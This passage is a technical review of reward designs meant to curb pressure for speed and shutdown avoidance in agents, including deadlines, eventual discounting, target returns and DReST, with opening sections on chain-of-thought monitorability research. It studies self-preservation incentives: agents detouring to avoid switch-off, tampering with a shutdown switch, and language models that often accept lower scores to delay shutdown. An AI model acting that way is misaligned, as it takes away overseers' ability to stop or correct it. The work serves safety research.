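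Guan, Wang and colleagues find in *Monitoring Monitorability* that models set to reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. This is a correlation across settings and doesn't test the effect of training for brevity. Length mattered less in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that can run the same layers several times before writing each token. When the number of loops rose from four to eight, changes in the length of the reasoning did not correlate significantly with changes in how well a monitor could read the reasoning.

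Frontier models seem to be getting harder to monitor, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from its own testing, but brief reasoning is only one possible cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what their reasoning reveals. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another possible cause. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says the decline in its Astra model's monitorability did not come from direct pressure on the reasoning.

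When compression does make reasoning less useful to a monitor, further training may reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after compression. They then rewarded it for reasoning that carried information about the model's output, without using a monitor in training, and its reasoning became easier to monitor again.

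## Reward designs that remove the pressure to be fast

The owner of the delivery robot wants the parcel to arrive and doesn't much mind when. A designer can bring the reward closer to this preference by dropping the discount, setting a deadline, or discounting only at the goal. The designer can also have the agent match a target return, or train it not to care how long it keeps running. This last design doesn't reduce the pressure to be fast, and all of them leave some unwanted incentive in place.

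### An undiscounted reward on arrival

With γ = 1 and no step penalty, the robot receives a reward of 1 no matter when it delivers the parcel. The expected return is 1 for the corridor and 0.95 for the shortcut, so the optimal robot takes the corridor, even if it is 2,000 steps long. Pausing for ten steps along the way does not reduce the robot's return.

Since all safe routes earn the same return at γ = 1, the robot also has no reason to walk around a vase, but any penalty above zero for breaking it is enough to provide one. With γ = 0.99, if knocking the vase over saves one step on a 20-step route, the robot gains about 0.008 by doing it, so a smaller penalty won't stop it.

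The ties make learning harder. An optimal robot's expected return is 1 wherever it can still guarantee delivery, and waiting for a step doesn't change that. A program that chooses actions only by comparing these values could wait forever, even though all its values are correct.

Without a discount, Q-learning can also get stuck on wrong value estimates, as Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose every estimate starts at 1 and a fallen robot lies at the foot of the stairs indefinitely. Each update sets the value of lying there to the reward of 0 plus the value of lying there one step later, which is 1. The estimate therefore stays at 1, as high as the value of reaching the office. If the fall ends the episode instead, the update uses a future value of 0 and the estimate comes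 down.

A trained robot's choice among the tied routes then depends on details such as the starting estimates and the random seed. Samiei and colleagues' goal-reaching agents did worse at γ = 1 than at slightly lower values, which fits these difficulties. A designer who needs a discount for learning can keep it and remove the known traps, but the robot will still hurry along the remaining routes.

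The robot can still favor speed at γ = 1. A constant risk of permanent breakdown at every step has the same effect as a discount, so the robot prefers short routes, but here it does so because they are more reliable. Random exploratory moves during training can have a similar effect near a stairwell, where each extra step risks a fall. And if the algorithm counts rewards from later episodes, automatic restarts again favor fast deliveries, because finishing one sooner starts the next one sooner.

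The larger problem is the pressure towards certainty. Removing the discount strengthens this pressure, because discounting limits how much time a precaution is worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off for good before it arrives, and the robot can prevent this by taking a detour. At γ = 0.99, a one-step detour only breaks even. At γ = 0.9999, an optimal robot will accept a detour of up to 100 steps. At γ = 1, it will accept a detour of any length, even if the risk is only one in a million.

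### A reward for arriving by a deadline

A designer can limit that time by giving a reward of 1 if the robot arrives within H steps and 0 otherwise, with no discount. When travel times are certain and the deadline is at least 20 steps, the optimal robot takes the corridor and gains nothing by hurrying. After the deadline, the robot can earn no more reward, so it has no reason to resist being switched off.

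Random delays complicate this. Suppose people sometimes block the way, so the robot moves forward with probability 0.9 at each step. The corridor now takes 22.2 steps on average. The shortcut still has a 5% risk of a fall but almost always meets a deadline of 22 steps or more, so it is worth 0.95.

| Deadline | Chance of arriving in time by the corridor | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| 22 steps | 62% | Shortcut |
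| 24 steps | 91% | Shortcut |
| 25 steps | 97% | Corridor |
| 30 steps | 99.99% | Corridor |

Even with a deadline of 24 steps, which is longer than the average trip, the optimal robot still takes the stairs. A designer who based the deadline on the average trip length would therefore get the behaviour the deadline was meant to prevent.

The table also shows that the pressure to be fast depends on the deadline. Saving one step helps only if the robot would otherwise have arrived exactly one step late. In the corridor, this happens with probability 5.2% when the deadline is 24 steps and 0.007% when it is 30. A tight deadline therefore creates several times more pressure than discounting at γ = 0.99, where saving a step is worth about 0.008, while a generous deadline creates almost none.

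The deadline also has to be known. If it is equally likely to fall at any step from 1 to 100 and the robot can't observe it, each extra step lowers the chance of finishing in time by one percentage point. The corridor is then worth 0.81 and the shortcut 0.86.

Resource acquisition follows the same pattern. In the earlier example, an agent could cut a 1,000-step task to 600 steps by first getting more computing power. With a deadline of 1,200 steps and no random delays, the agent gains nothing from the extra computing power. With a deadline of 900 steps, it needs that power to finish in time, so getting it raises the reward from 0 to 1. Under discounting at γ = 0.99, the gain was only about 0.002.

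A softer version replaces the hard limit with a gradual penalty. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a language model to plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to available ingredients. The agent gets a positive reward only for a complete plan. Its first 20 calls to a chemistry model carry no penalty, and each further call adds a penalty of 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.3. A similar penalty applies to plans with too many stages. These penalties apply to effort rather than elapsed time, but a designer could penalize time steps in the same way.

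If the delivery robot lost 0.02 for each step beyond 20, a safe corridor of 22 steps would be worth 0.96, which is more than the shortcut, but one of 23 steps would be worth 0.94, which is less. The penalty reaches its maximum at 35 steps, so a 200-step delivery earns the same 0.7 as a 35-step one, and the robot gains nothing by hurrying after that point. The maximum also keeps a very late parcel worth much more than a lost one, which ordinary discounting does not do.

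Dalrymple proposed a deadline for more capable agents in 2022, in the form of a preference for shutting down after a set time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), who cite the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, think such a timer would help, but doubt that any duration is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. The problem is milder for the parcel robot, because a generous deadline gives it only a little more time to do harm.

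### Discounting only at the goal

A single deadline doesn't suit a goal that the agent should keep reaching, such as patrolling between two rooms forever. The total reward is infinite without a discount, and with a discount it depends on how often the agent gets the reward. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) propose applying the discount at each visit to the goal instead of at each time step, in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*.

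Under this rule, called *eventual discounting*, the agent receives 1 each time it is in a goal state. The discount factor is γ for a step that leaves a goal state and 1 for every other step. The first visit counts as 1, the second as γ and the third as γ², however much time passes between them. A run with n visits has a return of

1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1) = (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ),

and a run that keeps returning to the goal forever has a return of 1/(1−γ).

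If the delivery robot's episode ends at the office, nothing is left to discount, so this design is equivalent to an undiscounted reward on arrival. If the robot can instead stay at the office and collect a reward of 1 at every step, the corridor is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and the shortcut is worth 95. The robot again takes the corridor, regardless of the corridor's length.

The design matters more when parcels keep coming. Suppose the next parcel is ready as soon as the robot delivers the previous one, each trip by the shortcut carries a 5% risk of a fall, and no one rescues a fallen robot. With an ordinary discount of 0.99 per step, always using the corridor is worth 4.5 and always using the shortcut 6.1. With eventual discounting at 0.99 per delivery, the corridor is worth 100 and the shortcut 16, because a robot that always uses the shortcut will eventually fall.

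#### Why a higher discount factor is not enough

With a single goal, a designer can make reliability come first by moving γ close enough to one. Voloshin and colleagues give an example in which this fails for a recurring goal. Action A always leads to a goal state that the agent then revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to a goal state that the agent occupies at every step from then on, and otherwise to a trap. Ordinary discounting gives

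- A: 1/(1 − γ²)
- B: α/(1 − γ)

With α = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, A is worth 50 and B is worth 95, so an optimal agent accepts a 5% risk of permanent failure. Raising γ doesn't help, because as γ approaches one, only the average reward per step matters, and that is 0.5 for A and 0.95 for B. Eventual discounting doesn't discount the steps between visits, so A is worth 100 and B is still worth 95.

The paper states that B wins at every discount factor whenever α is above one half, but its formula supports a slightly weaker claim, that B wins only if α exceeds 1/(1+γ). At α = 0.6, for example, an agent with γ below about 0.67 chooses A. But discounting that heavily would cause other problems, and for any α above one half, the risky action, B, wins once γ is close enough to one.

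#### The guarantee and its limits

Eventual discounting doesn't always select the most reliable policy, because an agent also collects reward in runs that later fail. Voloshin and colleagues bound the error. Let m be the largest average number of goal visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. The success probability of the policy with the highest return is then at most

2·m·log(1/γ)

below the best achievable, where log is the natural logarithm. If m is 5, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 points at γ = 0.9999.

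To see where this comes from, multiply the return by 1−γ. A run that succeeds forever then scores 1, and one that fails after n visits scores 1 − γ^n, which is at most n·log(1/γ). A policy's scaled return is therefore at least its success probability and exceeds it by at most m·log(1/γ). The policy with the highest return can beat a more reliable one only within that margin. (This argument gives a bound half as large as the published one.)

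The error can matter in practice. Suppose one policy patrols forever in 90% of runs and fails at once in the rest, while another always makes exactly 500 visits and then breaks down. At γ = 0.99 the first is worth 90 and the second 99.3, so the agent chooses the policy that is certain to fail. It switches to the first policy only when γ is above about 0.9954. If there are infinitely many policies, there may be no upper limit on how many times a policy can succeed before failing. In that case m is infinite and the bound is useless at every γ. With finitely many states and actions, m is always finite.

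Voloshin and colleagues tested agents on small grids, on continuous maps and in a simple driving simulator, and the agents learned to do what the designers had asked. All of the agents used eventual discounting, and the experiments compared learning with and without a method for reusing experience. The results show that agents can learn under eventual discounting, but only the theorem supports the claim that it makes them more reliable than ordinary discounting does.

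Learning can also get stuck, just as it can with an undiscounted reward, because the discount factor is always 1 in a trap with no goal states. Fixing the value at zero in every such trap prevents this, but it requires knowing where the traps are.

Bozkurt and colleagues had earlier avoided this by using two discount factors below one, a lower one at goal states (say, 0.99) and one much closer to one everywhere else (say, 0.9999). They prove that a policy's value approaches its success probability if both factors approach one and the factor for non-goal states does so much faster. This keeps the learning problem well defined but leaves a little pressure for speed. With a single delivery, the corridor has a value of 0.998 and the shortcut 0.949, but the robot again prefers an 18-step corridor to a 20-step one.

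#### Stopping the clock elsewhere

Both schemes fit White's framework, in which the discount factor can differ between transitions. Silviu Pitis has since derived a similar form of discounting from axioms of rational choice. His version lets the factor sometimes exceed one, provided that rewards are discounted in the long run.

A designer could set the discount factor to 1 while a person has paused the delivery robot. A ten-step pause would then no longer lower the robot's return, so taking a nine-step detour to avoid the pause would. The robot would still hurry the rest of the time. But the factor should be 1 only when the robot can't do anything useful. If it could keep moving while the software counted it as paused, it would gain by getting itself paused as often as possible.

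### Matching a target return

The designs so far change the reward but keep an agent that maximizes it. A designer can also keep the discounted reward and give the agent an *aspiration level*, a target that its average return should match and not exceed. At γ = 0.99, a target of 0.8 corresponds to arriving after about 22 steps. The corridor takes 20, so the robot has about two steps to spare. To average exactly 0.8, it could arrive at step 22 in about 80% of episodes and at step 23 in the rest.

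SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, proves that an agent with a correct model of its environment can meet any target for average return between the lowest and highest achievable. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one. The project also warns against this method, because an agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature could meet its target by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

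The delivery robot can meet its target in equally bad ways. It could take the shortcut in 93% of episodes and deliberately fall down the stairs in the others. Or it could always take the shortcut and, if it survives, wait outside the office until about step 17, wasting the time it risked a fall to save. The target therefore removes the need to hurry but gives the robot no reason to prefer the corridor.

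#### Passing the target along

To avoid extreme plans, SatisfIA has the agent update its target at every step. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest average return it could still get from each state and after each action. It then picks two actions, one that can meet the target or would fall short and one that can meet it or would overshoot, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average return match the target. When it sees the resulting state, it sets a new target at the same relative position in that state's range.

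The project illustrates this with an agent that goes shopping for apples. Walking always gets it to the market in time, while public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose its target is an average of 3 apples. It can meet this by walking and buying three. If it takes public transport, it averages 2 apples if it always buys three and 4 if it always buys six. The target is halfway between these averages, so on reaching the market the agent sets a new target halfway between 3 and 6, at 4.5. It meets this by tossing a coin to choose between the two purchases. Including the trips when it misses the market, it averages 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples.

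The same rule makes the robot wait outside the office. The shortcut's average return can be anywhere from 0 to 0.859, and once the robot is past the stairwell, that range becomes 0 to 0.904. The target rises in proportion, from 0.8 to 0.842, because the agent needs a higher return in successful runs to make up for the failed ones. The new target corresponds to step 17.

#### Choosing among the policies that match

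SatisfIA presents the number of matching policies as an advantage. Usually only a few policies maximize a return, but many reach a given average, so the designer can choose among them by a second criterion, such as how much they change the environment or how much the return varies. For the delivery robot, choosing the policy with the least variable return is enough to rule out the stairs, because a fall always gives 0 while a corridor delivery can stay very close to 0.8.

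The second criterion then largely determines the robot's behavior, and it may bring back some of the old pressures. A 1% chance of being switched off also makes the return more variable, so a robot that minimizes variation has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Aiming for an exact target can also be a form of optimization. If a designer rewarded the agent for how close each delivery came to 0.8, the agent would be maximizing accuracy, and could always gain a little from a better clock, more reliable motors or fewer people in the corridor. SatisfIA avoids this problem by applying the target to the average, so two policies that average 0.8 are equally acceptable, and extra precision in a single run earns nothing. But the agent still needs an accurate model of the world to predict its average, and the guarantee fails if the model is wrong.

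The target also has to leave enough slack, because it removes the pressure to hurry only while the agent can reach it with time to spare. If an unexpected ten-step pause interrupts a robot that was aiming for 0.8, the earliest it can arrive is step 30, for a return of 0.74. It can no longer reach its target, so it will hurry if it tries to get as close as it can. A target of 0.6 corresponds to arriving at step 51, which leaves plenty of time for the pause.

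Satisficing is more permissive because it requires a return of *at least* 0.8. The fastest available policy meets that requirement, so a satisficer can still maximize. The project's aspirations rule out maximizing when the target is below the maximum, although an interval is also considered as a replacement for the single value. A target can also apply to the probability of success. If the robot has to succeed in exactly 95% of episodes, it can take the shortcut every time, or take the corridor and fail on purpose once in twenty trips.

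#### What happens when the agent has to learn

Early experiments with Q-learning and its neural-network version suggest that matching a target return is harder than maximizing return. The simplest method chose actions at a fixed point between the worst and the best in every state. In a repeated choice among slot machines, the return rose in line with that setting. In a boat-racing gridworld, it rose roughly with the square of the setting, so a designer couldn't tell in advance which setting would produce a given return.

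Another method subtracts each reward from the target and carries the remainder forward. This is simple, but the agent can overshoot. If the target is 10 and the first action happens to yield 15, the agent may have no way to lose the extra 5.

Rescaling the target within the range of achievable returns solves that problem in theory, but agents trained this way learned less reliably. Early in training on the slot machines, they underestimated the return they could get, so they took the best actions and exceeded the target. Later they compensated by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode. These agents need accurate estimates of how much each action is worth, whereas a maximizer only has to rank its actions correctly.

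Learning the top and bottom of the range separately improved rescaling, which matched the subtraction method on the slot machines and the boat race after a million training steps. It still did poorly in an empty room with an exit, the task most like a delivery. One untested explanation is that the agent used to estimate the lowest return stayed in a corner and the one used to estimate the highest went straight to the exit, so neither estimate covered the states in between. These tests were small and preliminary, but they give no evidence yet that an agent can learn to deliver a parcel at a chosen pace.

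### Neutrality about episode length

Thornley and colleagues start from the problem of agents that resist being switched off. They want an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, where a run's length is the time until the agent is shut down. They count an agent as having no preference when it chooses at random. An agent with these preferences might work hard at its task in whatever time it gets, without trying to get more time.

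Their reward, *DReST*, is short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent repeats the same task many times, in a series of mini-episodes, without being able to tell which one it is in. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out with equal rewards. The agent then gets less reward for lengths it has chosen often. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent has chosen the long run eight times and the short run twice. The next long run gives 0.73 times its normal reward, and the next short run gives 1.37 times.

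A series of two mini-episodes shows why choosing the length at random is best. The first gives a reward of 1 for a perfect run of either length. The second gives 0.95 if the agent repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't switch deliberately, because it doesn't know which mini-episode it is in. It can control only the probability p of the long run, and the chance of repeating a length, p² + (1−p)², is smallest when p is one half. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one mini-episode, every policy with the highest expected return chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

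#### Results in gridworlds

One experiment tested DReST in a small maze with three coins and a button. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 mini-episodes.

*Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths and 0 for a fixed one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The ordinary agents pressed the button nearly every time and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents did.

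In a complex task, a designer may not know the right divisor m, so the researchers left it out in another maze and varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. Average neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

#### What it does to the delivery robot

Under DReST, the delivery robot still hurries. Thornley and colleagues want agents to prefer finishing a task sooner, and suggest using the discount factor to create that preference. If the robot runs for 50 steps whichever route it takes, the runs have the same length. At γ = 0.99, it still takes the stairs and still makes a nine-step detour to avoid a ten-step pause.

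An ordinary robot and a neutral one behave differently when someone may switch them off. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the robot will be shut down at step 10, and otherwise it runs until step 50. The robot can spend one step interfering with the switch to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 1%. For an ordinary robot that takes the corridor, interfering raises the expected return from 0.41 to 0.80. A neutral robot leaves the switch alone because it considers each run length separately. In a 10-step run it doesn't deliver the parcel either way, and in a 50-step run interfering makes the parcel arrive one step later.

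The theorem about DReST covers agents that choose a length directly, so it doesn't apply to this example, where the agent gives something up to change probabilities. Thornley and colleagues need further assumptions to extend it to such agents. They compare an agent that violates these assumptions to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it, and they expect training to discourage such wasteful behaviour.

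DReST has its intended effect only if the designer keeps the time of shutdown separate from the time of delivery. If the episode ended on arrival, a faster delivery would be a shorter run, and DReST would reward a robot with safe corridors of 18 and 20 steps for using each about half the time. This would remove the preference for the faster corridor by making the robot vary its speed at random, which isn't what the reward is for.

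#### Tests on larger models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested DReST on neural networks. In unseen gridworlds, DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, compared with 0 for ordinary agents. They also scored 11% to 17% higher for usefulness, perhaps because random choices kept them from overfitting to the training mazes. The team replaced its language-model results in October 2026 after finding that the order of the answer options had partly caused the original results.

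The *Towards shutdownable agents* update covers four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In training, the models read about a task and chose when to be shut down and how good their work would be. On new tasks of this kind, DReST models scored 0.65 to 0.88 for neutrality, while models trained on the task score alone scored below 0.06. Both groups nearly always chose the better work for a given shutdown time.

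A harder test measured whether the models would accept a lower score at each shutdown time to influence their shutdown. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown and can reduce it to 25% by writing a script. Writing the script takes time away from its work, which lowers its score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late. The average score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5 because late shutdown becomes more likely. A neutral model should refuse. A second test used cases where the average gain was small. The table gives the share of answers in which the model accepted the lower scores.

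| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, but in the main test all four still paid in about two-thirds of their answers or more. General randomness can't explain the whole effect, because it could only pull the rates towards 50%, and Qwen3-14B went from 62% before any training to 45% in the second test. The models also still changed their shutdown time at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work for a given length. All of these were written choices about imaginary tasks, and we don't know whether an agent that could reach a real switch would behave the same way.

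#### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that longer runs are often better because they give the agent time to do more good. A neutral agent passes up that benefit half the time, and the loss has no limit, since a designer can add any number of coins that the agent can reach only in the longer run. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

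The objection is correct for the mazes, although the relative loss is limited. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths and does its best in each still averages at least half of what the better length offers. Thornley and colleagues accept the loss there, because an agent that reliably chose the longer run would have the preference they want to avoid. They argue that neutral agents can still be useful in the real world, where the time of shutdown is usually uncertain and agents can rarely choose it outright. The October update leaves testing this to future work. Thorstad also doubts that the loss is worth accepting, because he thinks there is only weak evidence that agents would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe.

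The table compares the five designs for the delivery robot, with γ = 0.99 where a design uses a discount.

| Design | Route | Pressure that remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted reward on arrival | Corridor | Unlimited time spent on making arrival more certain | Proof; learning is less reliable |
| Reward for arriving by a deadline | Corridor, if there is enough slack | Strong hurry when the deadline is close or unknown | Calculation; similar penalties in use |
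| Discounting only at goal states | Corridor | Certainty, and many visits before a failure | Theorem; agents can learn under it |
| Target return of 0.8 | Either, depending on a second criterion | Hurry if a delay puts the target out of reach | Theorem; weak results in learning |
| DReST | Shortcut | All of the hurry, but less reason to delay shutdown | Theorem; gridworlds and written choices |
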